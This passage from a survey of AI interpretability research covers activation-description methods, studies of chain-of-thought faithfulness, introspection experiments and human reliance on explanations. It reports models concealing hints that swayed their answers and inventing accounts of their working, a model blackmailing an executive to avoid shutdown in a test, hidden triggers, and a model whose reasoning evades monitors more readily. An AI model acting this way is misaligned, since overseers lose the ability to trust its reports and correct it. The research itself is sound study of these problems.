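Untrained copies wrote nonsense, because the verbaliser had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given only the text, not the activation. They asked it what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and they admit that this wording is leading. Training on these descriptions gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training to reduce the rebuilding error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

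A careful guess based on the text alone therefore achieved about half the final score. The rest suggests that the verbaliser learned to report things about the activation that the guess missed, although some of the improvement may come from a better reconstructor. The final scores support the idea that a long description in existing words can capture much of an activation. But the reconstructor was a copy of the same model, trained together with the verbaliser, so a person might get much less from the same descriptions.

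A higher score also doesn't guarantee a more useful description. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than the ones for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained specific information, such as facts about the user. On one of these tests, the long training to reduce the rebuilding error raised its accuracy only from 83% to 86%.

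### Changing the text to change the behaviour

If a description states something that the model uses, changing the statement should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

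The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results, suitably scaled, to the model's real activation:

new activation = old activation + strength × (rebuilt from edited text − rebuilt from original text)

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

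The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. The researchers ruled this out in another test. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Neither word names a number, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through the public version of the model.

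Descriptions have also helped to find faults that people could then confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one conversation, descriptions of its activations included a Russian-speaking user well before the answer, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious clue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with answers still in the original language. In the test with the invented Oxford study, agents with access to these descriptions could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, but only when the descriptions were of a layer before the middle of the network. Descriptions of a later layer included individual habits but not reward models.

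### False statements and private codes

The descriptions contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the descriptions against the text the original model had read, and found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Broad themes were right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description gave the correct subject but also mentioned a specific chronicle that did not appear in the passage.

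True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes. This is sensible, but a recurring theme can still be wrong if the verbaliser makes the same mistake at every token.

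These checks apply only to a description's claims about the text. Anyone can read a conversation and judge whether the user seems to be Russian, but nobody can look up whether the model had encoded that. Claims about the model itself could have a higher or lower error rate than claims about the text.

The two models could also have developed a private code, because the training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, whether or not it makes sense to a person. In early runs that skipped the training on Opus 4.5's descriptions, some of the text became garbled even as the score rose. To look for a subtler code in the final system, the researchers reworded descriptions without changing their meaning and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

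| Change to the description | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Put the points in a different order | Small drop |
| Paraphrased it | Small drop |
| Translated it into French | Small drop |
| Removed contradictions to make it coherent | Large drop |
| Shortened it to two or three sentences | Large drop |

The first three changes should have broken any code based on word order or exact English phrasing, and the drop in score they caused did not grow during training. The last two changes removed content, so a lower score was expected. But making the text coherent removed information the reconstructor used, which suggests that contradictory statements can carry information about an activation. A person would discard one of two contradictory statements, but both may help the reconstruction. These checks also can't rule out machine-only synonyms like "lack", because a paraphrase might use another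 word with the same hidden effect.

### What a model is poised to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that takes less computation and needs no second language model to write descriptions. It finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

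The method starts with a tiny change to one number in an activation. This change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the activations in the last layer, from which the model computes a score for every token. The software calculates the slope of each effect and averages the slopes over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final activation at this or a later token) / ∂(activation at this token)

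To read an activation h, the software multiplies it by J, applies the model's normal final step, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the lens gives each token the direction in which a small step raises that token's score fastest, on average over contexts. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose a step in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 in three texts. The average is 0.5, so this direction generally prepares the model to say "spider". If a step in another direction raises the score by 1.5 in one text and lowers it by 0.7 and 0.8 in the others, the average is 0 and the lens leaves that direction out.

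Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

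The lens can read only a small part of an activation. In the middle layers, where it works best, about 25 token directions were active at a time, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* warns that this is not the same as 10% of the information.

The part of a concept's pattern that the lens can read is small, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's pattern into the readable part, typically 6% to 7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping in another item's readable part put that item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

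### What works without the readable part

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest token directions at every position in a range of layers. They spared any token the model was about to produce, so that they would not merely prevent it from writing its answer. Under the strongest version, the tasks fell into two groups:

| Scores close to normal | Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
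|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step reasoning |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions from memory |
| Telling positive from negative text | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The length of the answers doesn't explain the difference, since trivia questions need only a few words. Mathematics problems were also much less affected when the model could write out its working, perhaps because it could then keep the intermediate results in its text. Choosing the odd one out hardly depended on the readable part, so a model may sort items by features that don't show up as words in the lens.

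A model can also represent the same fact in two forms. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so.

In another experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length. To do this, it had to keep track of how many characters it had written and break the line at the right point. It did so, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke lines. A correct reading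 of what the model is ready to say can therefore miss the computation that controls its behavior.

### Reproductions and limits

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes how he tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping directions changed what the model reported in the expected way, but only weakly, and the lens found concepts shared between languages. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the reproduction or to Qwen being a weaker model.

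The results on two-step questions were ambiguous. Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, possibly because the questions were too easy. The directions for France and Paris, for example, may both contain a general "Frenchness", so changing one would also change the other even if the model takes no real step from country to capital. In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain by this overlap. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

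*J-Space* contains a smaller reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, using a version of the spider question. "Spiders" was the lens's top word in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" appeared. An older method, which reads each layer as if it were the last, found "spider" only after layer 26. The reproduction uses one prompt, and the article describes no swap, so the result shows that the lens can find the word earlier than the older method, but not that the model used it.

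Interpreting the words also takes judgement. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the count of 25 active concepts is too high because several tokens can stand for one idea. The two neuroscientists discussed the work with the Anthropic team during the research, and later experiments supported their suspicion. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only one or two of them appeared in any one layer, and about six across all the middle layers. When it read a list of animals, the lens soon contained nearly all 80 words on the list, including ones the model had not yet read. A long list of words in the lens may therefore represent a single concept, such as "animals".

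The lens also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the fact that spiders have eight legs or from a story about eight people running from a spider. Concepts that need several tokens appear in pieces, and Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some readings.

Removing a word can have misleading effects too. In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that would have let it blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for these words, it did so in 13 of 180 runs. They concluded that recognising the test had helped prevent the behaviour. Nanda points out that removing the directions may also have stopped the model from writing such words, and what a model writes affects what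 it does next. The model called the scenario a test 3% of the time after the removal, down from 71%, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### What remains untranslated

Natural language autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variation in activations unexplained, and the Jacobian lens leaves at least 90%. Some of this unexplained variation can still be described in human language. Gurnee and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder features the lens didn't capture were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. For example, "This line has 46 characters so far" is an ordinary English sentence, even if the model doesn't normally represent that fact in a form it could put into words.

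Qwen's vocabulary includes tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Nanda's team found that one of these, meaning "what does this mean", appeared in the lens when the model read sentences whose genre was unclear. A lens limited to single English tokens could not have listed it, but English speakers can understand it through a short phrase, without a new word. So far, these methods support the claim that existing language can express many machine concepts if it isn't restricted to single words.

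Cases are harder when nobody has a sentence to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which are inputs that set off a behaviour someone has planted in a model. The model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. Their autoencoder also describes only one activation at a time, so it can't show how a model combines information across layers or what procedure it follows. A sparse autoencoder could have features for non-robust patterns in images, but someone labelling those features from the images that activate them most strongly might name only the object in the photographs.

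Researchers can tell a true translation from a plausible one only in cases where the two would differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their information tests. A good test would therefore compare the verbaliser's description of each activation with one from an equally capable model that is given the text but not the activation. Researchers would alter some of the activations in ways that can't be inferred from the text. If the verbaliser is translating the activation, only its description should mention the change.

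When researchers added a direction for "being tested" to Opus 4.6's activations, descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned testing more often on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction made such mentions rarer. This happened even on evaluations where the model's own answers never mentioned a test. But the researchers chose the concept they were looking for, and English already has a name for it.

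The other half would test whether the descriptions help people. One group would read the verbaliser's descriptions, another would read the guesses based on the text, and both would predict how the model responds to new inputs. The altered cases would matter most, because the guesses should fail there. Researchers could also change one statement in a description, rebuild the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as that statement implies while unrelated behaviour stays the same. If people predicted no better with the descriptions than with the guesses, the descriptions would be only plausible commentary on the text, even if another copy of the model could accurately rebuild the activations from them.

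## Do a model's own words describe how it works?

People can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. It replies in fluent sentences, with no need for a sparse autoencoder or a lens, and even researchers sometimes treat such text as showing how the model works internally. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It estimates that 244 of them presented this text as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

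An account of a model's reasoning is plausible if it describes a sensible way to reach the answer, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but they need other evidence about the model to judge faithfulness.

### Two routes to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They split its activations into features and mapped how the features affected each other and the answer. They found two parallel routes. On one, features for rough sizes, such as "about 36" and "about 60", led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, which used only the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

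Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they do. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between them. From 92, the distance to 95 is 3 and the distance to 85 is 7. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would pick out 95, while an estimate of 89 would have favoured 85. (The network doesn't measure these distances. Each route raises the scores of the numbers that fit it, and 95 fits both.)

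The last-digit feature was also active outside sums, when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently because the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar division, in which some components of a model approximate the size of a sum and others compute exact properties, such as whether the sum is even.

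The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That method is correct, but when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

Claude probably described the schoolbook method of carrying the one because its training text contains many people explaining sums that way. A model learns to describe carrying by predicting such explanations, but it learns to add by predicting the results of sums, using whatever method reduces the error. Nothing in training requires the explanation to match the method the model uses. People often can't report how they reach a decision either, but a pupil who carries the one on paper has at least used the method they describe.

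### Working backwards from an answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the model's input while it writes the answer. The chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, but it may not.

The same researchers compared three pieces of working by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its features showed that it really computed the root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and seems to have guessed. In the third, it needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user had suggested that the result was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. (The actual value, in radians, is about 0.76.)

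To check the third case, the researchers changed the user's suggestion, and each time the model's working arrived at the new number. In the square-root problem, the model computed 8 as the root of 64 whatever the user suggested. The researchers had picked these examples knowing what they might find, and their tracing method can miss parts of a computation. But anyone can change the suggestion and see the working change to match it, without access to the model's internals.

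### Hints that go unmentioned

Larger studies use the same idea. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful account should mention it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose working acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

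Chen and colleagues ran the best-known study of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hints tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged them, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

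Young repeated the test with 12 open models on 498 questions, using hints that pointed to wrong options, and obtained 10,276 switched answers. On average the working acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The type of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint claimed | Working acknowledged it |
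|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' explanations mentioned hints most often when the hints looked like cheating and least often when they involved social pressure. So a user who says "you told me B last time" may change a model's answer to B and then read an argument for B that never mentions the remark.

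The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. When Young scored the same answers with keyword rules and a panel of three other models, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. A user can learn from these rates that models omit real influences, but not how often a particular chatbot does.

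Many users read only the final answer, so they don't learn about the hint if only the working mentions it. With a rough keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working and about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working.

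Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justifies it with a different argument each time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting a hint does not make a model's written reasoning unfaithful, because no one should expect a step-by-step account to include everything the network computes. This is reasonable for minor influences, but less convincing when the hint changed the model's answer, because the account then leaves out the main reason for that answer.

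### When a task needs written working

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, responded to the hint studies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It argued that a model can use a hint that says "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning, so it has little need to mention the hint. METR expected the written reasoning to be more informative when a model could not do the task without it.

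To test this, METR collected maths problems that were too hard for the models and had whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. It then added clues that gave the answer away. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer plainly, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a brainteaser. If a model solved a problem with a clue after failing all ten times without one, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR also asked the models to decipher each clue without writing anything first. If a model gave the correct answer a probability of 1% or less under this condition, METR counted the clue as requiring working.

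Across 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This is far better than the earlier rates, but the standard was more lenient. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that invents a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, and later adds 7 to get 23, still passes because it shows the steps. When METR required the working to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues. The result therefore gives more reason to trust that written working shows a model's steps than that it shows where those steps came from.

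METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the working and judge whether the first model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that needed no working. The task may have been unusually easy, because a model that cannot solve a problem cannot write a proper solution, which makes a right answer look suspicious. The false alarms would also matter if misconduct were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, there would be about 38 of them for every real case.

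Evidence from activations supports METR's distinction. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while the models were still writing. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the classifiers could read the answer long before the text revealed it, so the models had in effect settled on an answer while their text still appeared to be working it out. The reasoning was more genuine on difficult questions with several steps. Stopping the models once the classifiers were confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easy set and up to 30% on the hard one, with similar accuracy.

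Some of the apparent deliberation was genuine. Passages that changed course or expressed a sudden insight appeared almost only in responses where the classifiers also found a large change in the model's favoured answer.

### Asking a model what it notices

A model's written working can be faithful because the model uses the text. Introspection would require the model to report an internal state that it has not written down. Researchers can't test this through conversation alone, since an invented report may sound the same as a true one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inserting a known state into the model. Anthropic announced the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

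While the model is processing a prompt, the researcher adds the direction for a concept, such as oceans, to its activations at a chosen strength. The researcher then asks whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, this experiment tests the model's own report. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a critical re-examination of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept correctly in about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength.

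The detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that always claimed to notice something would never miss an insertion. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when models answered in the assistant role they had learned in post-training, so post-training seems to bring out most of the ability.

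If a model detected 20% of insertions and had no false alarms, its "yes" would be good evidence of an insertion, but its "no" would be very weak evidence that there wasn't one. In 100 trials, half of them with an insertion, it would answer "yes" 10 times, always correctly. It would answer "no" in the other 90, and 40 of those (44%) would have had an insertion.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify the inserted concept, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". They needed less text to report an insertion than to name the right concept, and wrong guesses tended to come earlier than right ones. This suggests that the models first detect a disturbance and then guess a likely word, much as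 Claude gave a familiar explanation for its sum.

These experiments show that a model's reports can depend on its internal state, which the addition example alone would not suggest. They don't show that a model can explain how it reached an ordinary answer, because the researchers inserted the concepts artificially, and nothing comparable happens when a model adds 36 and 59.

### Working that leaves ordinary language

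Written working is useful only if people can read it, and some kinds of training don't encourage that. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it for correct final answers. If p(z) is the probability of writing a particular piece of working z, the average reward for a question is

Σ p(z) × p(correct answer | z), added up over all possible z

No term in the formula measures whether anyone can read z. If clear English and a string of fragments each lead to the right answer 90% of the time, they earn the same reward. If the fragments lead to it 91% of the time, training favours them. By contrast, training a model to imitate written solutions penalises it for departing from their wording.

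DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a predecessor of R1, produced working that was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes this reward as the proportion of words in the working that belong to the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test on a smaller model, in which language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but remained stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

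Text that mixes two languages is still readable to someone who knows both, and bilingual people mix them too. Some of the reasoning that models write is much stranger. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces fragments from OpenAI's GPT-5 that include the phrase "Ear illusions". It also cites a 2025 study by Jose, which found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote unintelligible passages in otherwise sound reasoning. Removing these passages considerably reduced the models' performance, so the text apparently helped the models even though people could not follow it.

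Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate written solutions. They then had other models guess the answer from part of the working, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the working was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, even when the two versions solved about equally many problems. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. The other two had to learn something new, so Sullivan and Koller infer that reward training makes the working harder to follow when a task requires new behaviour.

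The inference is plausible, but it rests on three models and one set of problems. The drift was mild compared with the fragments from GPT-5. In one example, a model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The readers were language models, and a person may be able to follow text that a small model can't. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that studies define legibility inconsistently, so their results are hard to compare.

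Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they suggest that developers may have to choose between performance and readable working. The proof doesn't establish that tradeoff, because they measure drift by how improbable a model makes the things people would write, including wrong answers. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time, the measured drift grows without limit as the model's probability of making the same mistake approaches zero, even if its working is in perfect English.

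Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift in this sense can come from the answers alone. They reply that on problems people can't solve, human-like working leads to wrong answers, so if such working leads to a right answer, its words must have changed meaning. But a problem most people can't solve may still have a correct solution that someone could write in plain language. DeepSeek's experience also suggests that making the working readable can reduce performance only slightly.

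A model's written reasoning can also become less informative while remaining readable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, an article in The Stack, quotes the model card's description of the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

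These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It does not claim that Astra's written working had moved away from ordinary language or that reward training caused the decline, so Astra is not evidence for the kind of drift Sullivan and Koller describe.

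### When to believe a model's account

The reasoning a model writes out is most credible when the task is too hard to do without it and a reader can check that each step leads to the next. An explanation written after a quick answer is much less credible, because the model may only be describing how people usually solve such problems. A model's claim that something did not influence its answer is less credible still, because models often leave out hints that changed their answers.

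If a chatbot recommends a treatment and denies that the user's own opinion influenced it, the user can test this by asking again in a new conversation without the opinion. Answers vary between attempts, so the test takes several tries with each version. If the opinion makes no difference, the chatbot's account has correctly predicted its behaviour, but it may still describe the wrong process. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the criticism that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

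Any model could have given the explanation about carrying the one, so it is useful to compare a model's account of itself with one from an equally capable model that sees only the text, as with descriptions of activations. If the second model's explanations predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, the first model's account would show no special knowledge of itself.

To test claims about a model's internal steps, researchers have to change those steps. When a model adds 36 and 59, for example, they could replace its feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "1 plus 2". The last digit of the answer should then be 3 whether the model carries or not. If it carries, it should answer 83, because 1 plus 2 leaves nothing to carry. If it instead combines the last digit with an estimate near 92, it should answer 93.

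## Do explanations help people rely on a system correctly?

An explanation can be true without changing how people use a system's advice. Rudin expects people who can read a model to notice its mistakes, and Esposito expects users to gain control by asking the system questions. London's case for well-tested black boxes also depends on users, because a reliable system helps only if people follow its advice. Researchers can test these expectations by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording which advice they accept.

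### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude that a questionnaire can measure, but only people's decisions show whether they rely on a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) is about how to measure such decisions.

Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them. A user who accepts all of its answers gets 80 right. Another user rejects half of the 20 wrong answers and a tenth of the 80 correct ones. This user gets 10 + 72 = 82 right, only two more than the first.

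In general, the user's accuracy is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p) × r × q

Here p is the system's accuracy, f is the share of correct answers the user rejects, r is the share of errors the user rejects, and q is the chance of finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. On yes-or-no questions q is 1, because only one other answer is left. If there were several options and q were 0.7, the selective user would get 79 right, fewer than if they had accepted every answer.

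The benefit of being selective also depends on how good the system is:

| System's correct answers out of 100 | User who accepts everything | User who rejects half of the errors and a tenth of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 78 |
| 80 | 80 | 82 |
| 90 | 90 | 86 |
| 95 | 95 | 88 |

The selective user stops benefiting once the system is right more than about 83% of the time. Users therefore need to get better at telling errors from correct answers. Making them more sceptical in general is not enough, and it does harm when the system is very accurate.

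Overall accuracy can also hide a big change in behaviour. If an explanation persuaded the selective user to accept everything, correct decisions would fall only from 82 to 80, but accepted errors would double from 10 to 20. The most informative experiments therefore report separately what people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

### Apartment prices with the formula in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most had help from a linear model that, like the spam filter, used one weight per feature. Some saw its formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or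 eight.

| | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 248 people | 247 people |
| Eight features | 247 people | 256 people |

Another 252 people had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. On ordinary apartments, the two models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented it.

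After ten practice rounds, in which they learned the actual prices, participants saw twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. For example, if a participant guessed $1.0 million, the model predicted $1.2 million and the participant then estimated $1.1 million, the simulation error was $200,000 and the deviation from the model was $100,000.

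People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at guessing the model's predictions, and in that sense understood it, but they did not follow it any more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature model. The model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments, so on average they would have done better to accept its predictions unchanged.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers had invented one of these apartments, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone raised the prediction by $700,000. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who did not see it.

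The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with any of the models estimated its price less accurately than people with no model, and those who could see the formula did worst. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match typical American prices, had similar results.

These findings count against the claim that people can oversee a model better if they can read it. The formula described the model completely and exactly, so the problem was not an unfaithful explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. People who were busy with the numbers may not have noticed that the apartment was odd. Of the four groups, the one that saw all eight features and their weights also had the most trouble predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates.

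The later experiments partly support this explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew that a model was involved, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far they moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who moved from $1.0 million to $1.3 million after a prediction of $1.4 million would score 0.75. The score was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model. However, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments, possibly because they had already looked at each apartment themselves. The third experiment also had a shorter practice phase and a different order of apartments, so this comparison is not conclusive.

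The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly by showing some participants a message that pointed out the unusual apartments. Without the message, people who could see the formula again corrected the mistakes less than those who couldn't. With the message, the difference practically disappeared, but seeing the formula still gave no advantage.

The experiments provide little evidence about Rudin's main use for readable models, which is to let specialists find faults before anyone relies on the model. Caruana's team found the asthma pattern by studying graphs at length, using their medical knowledge. An online worker judging a dozen apartments is more like a busy loan officer, who has no time to inspect the model and would need to notice errors case by case.

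### Explanations that persuade

Earlier studies had often found that people made better decisions when a system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the system alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, for instance, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the system 74.6%, and the system alone 87.0%, so using the system without the people would have given the best results. If a system is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their decisions, even an explanation with no useful content.

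Bansal and colleagues used a model about as accurate as its users, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their studies involved 1,626 people and three tasks. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were mostly positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one and 50 book reviews in the other. The model got 84% of these right. In the third, people answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The model got 65% of those right.

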